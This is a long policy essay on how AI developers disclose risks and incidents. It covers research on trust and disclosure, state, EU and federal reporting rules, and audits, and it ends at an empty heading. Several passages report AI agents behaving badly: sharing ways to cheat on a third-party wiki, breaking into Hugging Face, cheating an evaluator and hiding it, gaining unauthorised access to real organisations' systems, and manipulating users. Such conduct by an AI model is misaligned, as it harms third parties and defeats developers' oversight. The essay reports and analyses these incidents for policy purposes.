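When people distrust an institution, reformers often ask it to publish more about itself. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), taken from lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that British schools, hospitals and universities had for years been publishing targets, league tables and reports, far more than in earlier generations. Yet people kept telling pollsters that they didn't trust these institutions.

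O'Neill argues that deception, rather than secrecy, destroys trust. Relatives keep secrets from one another and still trust each other because they don't expect lies. Publishing more doesn't stop an institution from lying, and it may encourage evasion. People who know the public will read their words may "massage the truth", as when a head teacher writes a bland reference that leaves out anything awkward.

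In O'Neill's view, people need information they can assess, from a source they can check. They have to be able to find out who made a claim, ask questions and see whether that person's earlier claims held up. A large number of documents doesn't help someone who can't do any of these things.

O'Neill's argument wasn't about AI, but it fits system cards quite well. Each card comes from a named company, and outsiders can repeat some of its tests on the released model. But few customers could judge the results, and nobody outside the company can count the incidents a card leaves out.

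O'Neill prefers what she calls "intelligent accountability", in which an institution explains its successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to judge them. She warns against replacing their judgement with whatever is easy to count. Schools, for instance, may choose easier exams to rise in a league table. A developer could similarly raise its transparency score by answering only the harmless questions.

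### The reply to O'Neill

The best reply is to accept O'Neill's standard and point out that nobody can check a claim a company keeps secret. Even if few people read a system card, specialists and journalists can pass on what they find in it. The German wiki episode became public because outsiders could read the agents' messages.

Disclosure may also improve a company's conduct, regardless of its effect on trust. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings, gives two examples from earlier research. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in such filings, and AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those differences. The audit is close to what O'Neill recommends, since outsiders did the judging.

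O'Neill's historical evidence is also weak. Trust may have fallen for other reasons, or institutions may have published more because people already distrusted them. And O'Neill herself doubts that polls measure trust, because people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. If the polls can't show that trust fell, they can't show that transparency failed to restore it either. (She says that she is judging the reforms by their own standard, which is fair, but it leaves the argument weaker against anyone who never relied on polls.)

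In a later chapter, *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, O'Neill calls transparency "an effective antidote to secrecy" but says that it demands too little for good communication. So the two sides agree that a company should tell people things they can use, and disagree mainly about how much good it does to publish everything else. Experiments can help here, because researchers can give different people different messages and compare the results.

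### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide how frankly to describe the new vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested different descriptions on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. As in the experiments on vaccine speed, the vaccine was imaginary. Some people read vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable". Others read specific information that was sometimes unwelcome, such as that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine.

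In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, people who read about a vaccine's drawbacks were slightly less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The paper describes the unwelcome facts as "barely more damaging" than the vague message.

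So an organisation can lose customers by being open while gaining their trust. If sales of an AI model fell after its developer published a bad test result, that wouldn't show that customers trusted the developer less, because they might have believed the result and decided that the model didn't suit them.

People don't always trust a more open message more, though. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 763 Germans who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines to rank four messages by how trustworthy they seemed. One message gave both benefits and harms in plain numbers, and 28% ranked it first. Slightly more, 29%, chose a message that gave only the benefit, as a single impressive percentage. O'Neill would expect this if readers can't tell which kind of information is more complete. The fewest, 19%,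 chose the most misleading message, which made the benefit look large and the harm look small.

Petersen and colleagues asked about trust in the authorities, while Wegwarth and colleagues asked about the messages themselves. The audience also matters. In British experiments summarised by The Communication Initiative, readers who started out neutral or opposed found balanced messages more trustworthy than persuasive ones. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, because much of their audience already distrusts them.

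### Does admitting uncertainty soften later bad news?

A developer often has to describe a new model before anyone knows how it will behave with millions of users. If the developer sounds confident, it may have to retract its claims later, but admitting its doubts may put people off.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison, conducted in November 2020 with 328 British adults. Everyone imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. For one group, the representative said it was 60% effective and would "significantly drive down" infections. For the other, the representative said it was 50% to 70% effective, explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and only hoped that infections would fall. Both groups then learned that the best research put the figure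 nearer 40%.

At first, admitting uncertainty had no measurable effect on trust in the representative. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version. The difference was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the cautious version would be more trusting about 60% of the time.

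The cautious representative was wrong too, because the true figure of 40% was outside the range of 50% to 70%. People still seem to have given some credit for admitting doubt. But the two announcements differed in tone as well as in their numbers, so it isn't clear which difference people were responding to.

Stedtnitz and colleagues removed that problem in a two-stage experiment with 2,165 British adults the following month. Everyone saw the same estimate of a vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and some also saw the range of likely values around it. Seeing the range didn't significantly reduce people's belief in the figures or their willingness to take the vaccine. When later data turned out worse than the estimate but within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine. The researchers didn't measure trust in whoever had supplied the figures.

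AI developers could also easily publish uncertainty ranges for many of their test results. When OpenAI tested Deep Research's protections, 1 of 38 attacks still worked. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 14%. A company that published this range would have less to explain if outsiders later found a rate of 8%.

Developers would find it harder to give a range for the largest risks. Experts disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control, for example, and no set of trials could supply a range. Stedtnitz and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from experts disagreeing, and that they react worse to vague words than to numbers.

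The uncertainty also has to be real. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped presenting the scientific consensus that vaccines don't cause autism and began to emphasise doubt. Researchers showed versions of its messages to nearly 3,000 Americans, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026). The new message reduced people's trust in health authorities and their willingness to accept vaccination, the University of Erfurt reports. A developer that attached "we can't be sure" to every finding, including those it was sure of, might lose trust in a similar way.

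### People who admit to using AI

The most discouraging evidence comes from Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*. In 13 experiments, people consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that the experiments involved more than 5,000 participants and gives some of the results:

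- students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading;
- investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use;
- clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

Softer wording didn't prevent the loss of trust, even when the person disclosing AI use explained that a human had checked the AI's work. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

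In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) studied how much detail a news outlet should give about its use of AI, using answers from only 34 readers. A one-line notice made no significant difference to trust in an article. A detailed notice reduced trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15 but left trust in political articles unchanged. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet after 50% of the sessions with no notice, 44% of those with a one-line notice and 28% of those with a detailed one. Everyone had the session without a notice first, so part of the difference may be due to the order.

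Most of these readers still preferred the detailed notice. They also checked an article's source more often when there was a notice, though many said they did so out of curiosity. O'Neill would presumably welcome more checking even if trust went down.

These experiments concern disclosure of AI use, which is different from a developer's disclosure of risks. A designer who admits to using AI reveals that a client may have paid for less human work than expected. Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust because people see the work as less legitimate. People already expect an AI company to use AI. When the company reports that its model has leaked data, people learn about a danger to themselves and may also learn that the company looks for such dangers and admits them.

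One lesson that probably does carry over is that people respond to the bad news as well as to the honesty, and the honesty may not make up for it. Schilke told Ober that the credit for being transparent "might be overshadowed by the penalty for what you revealed".

### One fault, two ways for it to come out

Suppose an AI developer discovers in March that its coding agent has copied some customers' passwords into files that other customers can read. The developer could announce this within a week and say how many customers are at risk, what it has repaired and what it still doesn't know. Or it could repair the fault quietly, and in June reporters could reveal both the fault and the developer's silence.

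*Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) describes the closest experiment. In it, 65 students at a Dutch university read a news story about an imaginary drug company whose cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. Some read that the company had announced the side effect at a press conference, and the others read that a national agency had discovered it. Afterwards, the students could order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read that the company had announced the problem, 59% ordered one, compared with 13% of the others. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between about 25 and 65 percentage points.

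In two further experiments, a company benefited from reporting its own fault only if it had a poor reputation. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people expect companies to protect themselves, so an admission is more surprising, and more impressive, from a company they already distrust. If that is right, AI developers have a lot to gain from candour, since most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies.

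Here is what the main experiments suggest about the leaked passwords:

| Experiment | What it suggests for the developer | Why it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | A frank account loses some customers but earns more trust than vague reassurance | Health authorities don't sell the vaccine |
| Batteux and colleagues | The news does less damage if the developer admitted at launch that it wasn't sure how secure the agent was | The speaker represented a government |
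| Stedtnitz and colleagues | Customers keep more confidence in the agent if the developer had published a range that includes the actual rate of leaks | The experiment didn't measure trust in the source |
| Schilke and Reimann | Reporting the fault costs trust, but exposure by reporters costs more | People admitted to using AI, not to harming anyone |
| Prajod and colleagues | A long explanation may lower trust more than a short one | The study had 34 readers and concerned news articles |
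| Fennis and Stroebe | Reporting the fault is better than exposure if the developer has a poor reputation | The fault was minor and the samples were small |

They all favour the developer that speaks first over the one that reporters expose, or at least don't contradict it. But in March the developer doesn't know whether reporters will ever find out. Suppose that the public's trust in it is 60 out of 100, and would be 50 if it reported the fault and 30 if reporters did. If the chance of exposure is p, staying quiet leaves it with an average of 60 − 30p. That is more than 50 whenever p is less than one third. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore report the faults that outsiders were likely to find and hide the others. (Volunteers who search the web for stray agents make hiding riskier.)

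Researchers disagree about which faults a company gains most by reporting. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that disclosing a problem first helped a company when its product had done harm. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found an advantage when the company had behaved immorally, but not when its product had done harm. The password leak is a product fault at first, and the three months of silence add a moral failure.

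### From health authorities to companies that want to sell something

When health authorities admit a vaccine's drawbacks, fewer people take it, and people may believe the authorities because the admission works against their own aims. A company's admission of fault also hurts the company, so it should be believable too, but the public has more reason to suspect a company's motives. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that reporting one's own bad news worked when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Such disclosure may work less well for a developer that publishes an incident report while advertising a new model or preparing to sell shares.

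Some of a developer's admissions also make its product look good. When a developer admits that its agents were clever enough to escape, customers also hear that the agents are clever, whereas admitting that a medicine causes headaches gives nobody a reason to buy it. Disclosing the leaked passwords would be better evidence of candour, because the leak doesn't make the product more attractive.

A company that discloses risks may also have competitors that keep quiet. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any. The few companies that acknowledge risks gain little credit and may attract criticism that their silent competitors avoid. The vaccine experiments didn't test this situation, because none included a second health authority that said nothing.

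The experiments also tested a single disclosure, while OpenAI has made many. Nobody knows whether a tenth admission increases trust as much as the first. Repeated admissions may lead people to see the company as honest or as careless.

### Audits and safety labels

Researchers have theorized about how disclosure by AI developers affects trust more than they have measured it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers can earn more trust by describing how they use their models internally than by saying nothing. The claim is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

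Somewhat more evidence supports audits. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which people consistently found an organisation's audited claims more credible than unaudited ones. They also cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. But the polling measured which kind of evaluation people prefer, and they might still distrust a developer that had passed an independent one.

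*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that an audit can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditor and failing the audit has serious consequences. People then have to decide whether to trust the auditor as well as the developer, a problem that O'Neill also noticed and that readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic encountered.

Results for labels are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on programs that manage people's investments, reviews earlier studies of labels. In those studies, seals of approval made people trust online shops more, but some other labels, including certificates for AI, had no effect. One study found that labels helped only up to a certain level of trustworthiness. The paper's title raises the possibility that a mathematical check of an investment program hardly affects the trust people report but strongly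 affects how they invest. That would fit O'Neill's view that actions are better evidence of trust than survey answers.

People seem to care who awards the label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), participants most often chose an unbiased third party.

Survey evidence also suggests that trust in AI depends more on confidence in those who develop and regulate it than on knowledge of the technology. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) describes a statistical model from a large international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In that model, the link between trust in AI and confidence in its developers and regulation had a strength of 0.62, compared with 0.11 for knowledge and training. But the influence may run the other way, with people who already trust AI assuming that somebody is supervising it properly.

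The same survey shows that such confidence can be only loosely related to the facts. Romanians rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate than Danes did (4.2 versus 3.7 out of 7) and trusted AI slightly more, even though both countries are in the European Union and have largely the same AI law.

### Is more trust the right goal?

Disclosure doesn't always increase trust in a developer, and it can lower average trust while making that trust more accurate. For example, the public might start with equal trust in two hypothetical developers, one careful and one careless, at 50 out of 100. A safety label that both could award themselves might raise both scores to 60. Honest reports of their test results might instead raise the careful developer's score to 60 and lower the careless one's to 20. Average trust would fall from 50 to 40, but customers would know which developer to avoid.

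*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a case in which disclosure rightly lowered trust. Several hundred people took advice from an AI agent that was trying to manipulate them, and some used an interface that pointed out the agent's tactics. On average, those people rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 3.5, compared with 5.0 among the others. The difference was 0.84 standard deviations, more than twice as large as the one Batteux and colleagues found.

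However, trust in AI in general also fell in both groups. If people judge all AI by one bad agent, a careless developer's incidents could reduce trust in a careful one. An honest report could also make readers think that every company has the same problem. Depending on what the other companies are really like, this could reduce trust in a careful developer or correct a mistaken belief that the others were safe.

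Most of the experiments can't show whether disclosure makes trust more accurate, because they didn't compare someone who deserved trust with someone who didn't. Schilke and Reimann's participants trusted a designer less for using AI, but that was a mistake if the designs were just as good. Batteux and colleagues come closer, because their overconfident representative deserved to lose more trust than the cautious one, and participants responded that way. A similar experiment on AI could describe a careful developer and a careless one, and test whether disclosure widened the gap in trust between them.

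A developer that aims only to raise trust has a reason to avoid some of the most useful disclosures. If the developer with the leaked passwords says nothing and nobody finds out, it keeps its 60 points, and its customers go on giving passwords to a company they would trust less if they knew about the leak.

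## Which rules could keep disclosure up with research?

Short deadlines would help most in rules that also cover incidents much less serious than a catastrophe, and the state laws of 2026 mostly don't cover those. California, for example, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the German wiki episode probably wasn't one. OpenAI's own framework does cover such episodes, but nobody can fine the company for ignoring it.

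### The rules in force or agreed

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of each new frontier model by the day of its release, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

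New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no company has had to obey it yet.

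The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. This period starts as soon as a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so the developer can't delay reporting until its own investigation reaches a formal conclusion.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and OpenAI has signed it. Under the code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

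OpenAI's voluntary framework dates from 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision to keep a case private can appeal to senior leaders.

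| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model | Release day | The public | $1 million |
| SB 53 | Internal use of frontier models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | $1 million |
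| RAISE Act | The same three events | As in California, but 72 hours for most incidents | The public for releases, the Department of Financial Services for the rest | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and national authorities | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
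| OpenAI's framework | Suspected misalignment | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public | None |

The figure for California's penalty comes from BillTrack50 (2025).

Some of the strongest models may fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in both state laws, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. The laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so the legal total could be higher than a company's own figure. But if a model is below the threshold, its developer doesn't have to publish a release-day report or tell either state about an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

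### Would OpenAI have had to report the German wiki?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
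- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Only the last could fit the wiki. A prosecutor might argue that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls when they shared ways to cheat there. But the state would also have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had increased, which is hard to do with notes on a neglected website. OpenAI could reasonably have decided it had nothing to report. New York defines an incident the same way, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference.

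The EU code doesn't clearly apply either. Constantin points out that its deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages isn't quite either one. OpenAI reported the episode to the European Commission anyway.

OpenAI's own framework fits best, because it favours disclosure even when the company isn't sure how much an incident matters. But the company generally puts complex cases that involve third parties on its slowest track. The wiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI might have given itself extra time.

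Suppose that OpenAI's officials learned of the wiki on Monday 10 August, which is consistent with Reuters' report that they had known for weeks by 4 September. If every rule had been in force and had covered the episode, these would have been the deadlines:

| Rule | Does it cover the wiki? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Probably not | 13 August |
| EU code | Unclear | 15 August as a security breach, 25 August as other serious harm |
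| SB 53 | Probably not | 25 August |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes | 18 or 26 August on the two faster tracks, no fixed date on the slowest |

OpenAI actually confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters exposed it. Any of these dates would have been an improvement, but only OpenAI's framework provides for telling the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. Neither state law requires a developer to warn the people whose website its agents have taken over, so the wiki's host might still not have been told.

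Even the break-in at Hugging Face isn't a clear case under SB 53. Nobody has reported a death or a billion dollars of damage, so California could have required a report only if the agents' deception met the last definition. It might have, because the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). The EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach fits better. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible, the company would have had until 25 July to report. It went public on 21 July.

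The legal deadlines also depend on the developer finding out about an incident. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If Anthropic hadn't looked, no reporting deadline would have started. New York's "reasonable belief" test helps when a company has the facts but is slow to draw the conclusion, but it doesn't require a company to search for facts. A reporting deadline would work better with a duty to check agents' records regularly.

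### Could a federal law replace the state laws?

Congress could override the state laws, but it hadn't done so by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More states were getting involved by then, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that a frontier safety bill had just passed in Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. The institute wanted Congress to override less state law and give the federal government stronger powers.

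The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter rules for larger developers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, praised the bill for overriding less state law than the June draft.

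The FRONTIER Act's penalties would make delay more expensive. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost a company $30 million. New York sets its fines per violation, so a company might pay the same amount whether its report is a day or a month late.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

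A federal standard can coexist with the state laws. California and New York can each accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. A company would then file reports under the federal rule, although New York would still ask for copies. Overriding the state laws is riskier for disclosure. If Congress blocked them before a federal agency had written its own rules, companies might have no legal duty to report for a while.

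Another bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, concerns how companies train and test their models. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would decide with other agencies what the developers of the largest models have to publish. This could fill a gap, because training data is among the subjects companies disclosed least about in the 2025 transparency index.

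Beyer says companies wouldn't have to give away their "secret sauce". But Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed to be more about creating new ways to sue AI companies than about transparency. Levine may be right that the bill would lead to more lawsuits, for example over copyrighted books. Whether that counts against the bill depends on whether the companies were entitled to use the books.

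### Reports due on release day

A release-day deadline protects the first people to use a model. SB 53 requires a report at release for any new or substantially modified frontier model, even if the company has already released a stronger one. It also covers public previews, because a company "deploys" a model when it lets outsiders use it. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish the model's card at launch rather than three weeks later.

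The deadline adds little delay if staff write the report while others are still testing, because the release has to wait only if the report isn't ready. California accepts an existing system card that contains the required information.

A company can meet the deadline without telling readers much. The law requires summaries of the risk assessments, but a summary can be very short. The company's own framework sets out when a modified model needs a new report, so a company could set a high threshold and release a series of updates that each fall below it. A company in a hurry could also run only three of its ten tests and publish those results on time. The deadline would be more useful if the report had to state how many days the testers had.

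### Reports triggered by internal use

Reports on internal use protect people from models that a company uses but hasn't released. California asks large developers for a summary of the risks every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. New York's regulator has to agree to any other schedule, so a company there can't decide on its own to report once a year.

Even three months between reports may be too long. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5. At that speed, a company could start using a model just after sending one report and replace it before the next was due. This would be less likely if a report were due within, say, two weeks of a model's first internal use.

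*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that SB 53 and the EU code both touch on internal use but don't specify what companies should disclose about it. The paper suggests four kinds of information:

- **Capabilities:** how the model compares with those on sale, how well it does on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal AI computing it uses.
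- **Use:** which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether anyone has tried to make it fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it does when the model behaves worryingly.

The paper counts a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work for the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. This definition is sensible because otherwise a company could avoid reporting on a model's most dangerous internal work by offering the model to customers.

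A well-run company should already have most of this information. Running the tests takes more work, and the paper suggests reporting new results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It also warns that news of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research could make competitors speed up. Companies could share such figures only with regulators, or with outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement. That would protect their secrets, but the public would have to trust whoever saw the figures.

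### Full detail for regulators and a summary for the public

Reporting in full to a regulator and in summary to the public takes a company little extra time, because it mostly has to prepare two versions of the same document. This approach also protects trade secrets and keeps details of weaknesses from criminals. But the summary may contain almost no information, and the regulator may have too few experts to understand the full report. New York deals with part of this problem by charging large developers for the cost of running its new office.

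Both states let companies remove trade secrets and security details from their published documents. A company has to describe what it removed and why, so far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later check whether the company had removed anything just because it was embarrassing. Both states also ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But a company can stay silent about a smaller incident without breaking that ban.

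Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies keep a record of each important decision, including the name of the person who made it. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would learn who was responsible, whether anyone had objected beforehand and what happened afterwards. Companies could withhold other details only for a stated reason and period.

They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A company that builds faster than it can check will fall behind or start skipping checks. No current rule requires this comparison, which is one of the few direct measures of whether oversight is keeping up with research.

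The figures would be easy to manipulate, though, because a company can shorten its checks by making them less thorough. They might also help competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed the proposal so that a company needn't reveal its capabilities, but rivals would very much like to know how long it takes to build a system. A company could avoid most of this problem by publishing only the ratio between its building and checking times and giving the actual times to its supervisor.

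### Third-party audits

An audit can deal with the main weakness of the other designs, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a company's account is complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet practical, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

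Even the audits hoped for in the near term couldn't guarantee that a company was honest. They would make lying harder, though, because auditors would interview staff and look at records of training, computing and safety decisions.

Audits take more time than the other designs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that a member of METR spent three weeks attacking only part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. If auditors needed that long for every part of a company before every release, they would either delay the releases or finish too late.

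Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing the parts of a company that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. Auditors would examine management and safety culture in depth from time to time, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the systems that change daily. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire when they changed. This seems a good way to keep up with fast research, although the monitoring software will also need checking.

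A company could evade an audit by choosing a friendly auditor, limiting what the auditor sees or hiring the auditor's staff afterwards. The proposed remedies are standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to supervise auditors, and other ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

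None of the rules in the first table requires audits. New York considered an audit requirement, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped it, along with protection for whistleblowers. California asks large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved with each new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting that no assessors were involved. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, and government investigators would report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry.

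On 29 September, President Trump announced that AI company leaders had agreed to voluntary outside assessments of their models and stricter internal controls. Companies would take these measures instead of facing new federal rules, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. The agreement could bring assessors into several companies much sooner than a law could. But if a company can choose its assessor and walk away after a bad result, it will learn more from the assessment than the public will. The next day, Quinnipiac published a poll in which 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI. Most also favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

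### Would the rules slow research or favour large companies?

Most of these duties would slow research very little. A quarterly summary or an incident report might occupy a few people for some days while the engineers keep working. An audit would slow research more, because researchers are often the people who can answer an auditor's questions. A release-day deadline can delay a product, but the company can keep training its next model.

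Writing an incident report also takes attention away from the incident. In the first 72 hours, the staff who understand what happened may still be trying to stop it. New York deals with this by asking only for a "short and plain statement", which the company can correct later. OpenAI knew about as much as such a statement requires when it announced the Hugging Face break-in within a day.

The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the usual worry that small companies can't afford the lawyers is a weak objection to them. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but New York's penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want to spare smaller firms. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter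 argues that tying the duties to spending on AI research lets smaller companies get on with building their products.

The exemptions are risky because a small company can still cause a serious accident. Audits could also favour big companies, even with the thresholds. If there are only a few good auditors, the biggest developers may book most of their time. A smaller company might then have to wait for an audit that its customers expect, even though no law requires it.

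### Paperwork without accountability

A company can comply fully with a disclosure rule without becoming any more careful. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards for companies' safety plans and required companies only to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. The final law still lets each company define its own danger thresholds.

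A large developer must by law comply with the framework it publishes, which gives it a reason to promise less. A company that tests a model for six weeks has broken the law if it promised two months for every model, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate testing". New York requires companies to describe their methods "in detail", which may help a little. Both states require a company that materially changes its framework to publish its reason within 30 days.

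The fines are also small for the companies that matter most. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. It might decide that paying the fine is cheaper than filing a bad incident report that could lose it a large customer. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue is a better deterrent, since it would be $300 million for the same company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record makes people accountable only if it can lead to consequences, such as a correction or a penalty. They also warn against judging people only by outcomes, giving the example of a surgeon who keeps the death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A rule that punished companies for the number of incidents they reported could do similar harm, because the easiest way to lower the number would be to stop looking for incidents. It would be better to punish late reports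 but not prompt ones.

Paperwork can still help prosecutors later. If a company publishes a framework in January and ignores it in June, a prosecutor can compare its conduct with the document. Without the document, the company could claim it had never promised anything.

### Can accountable companies deploy faster?

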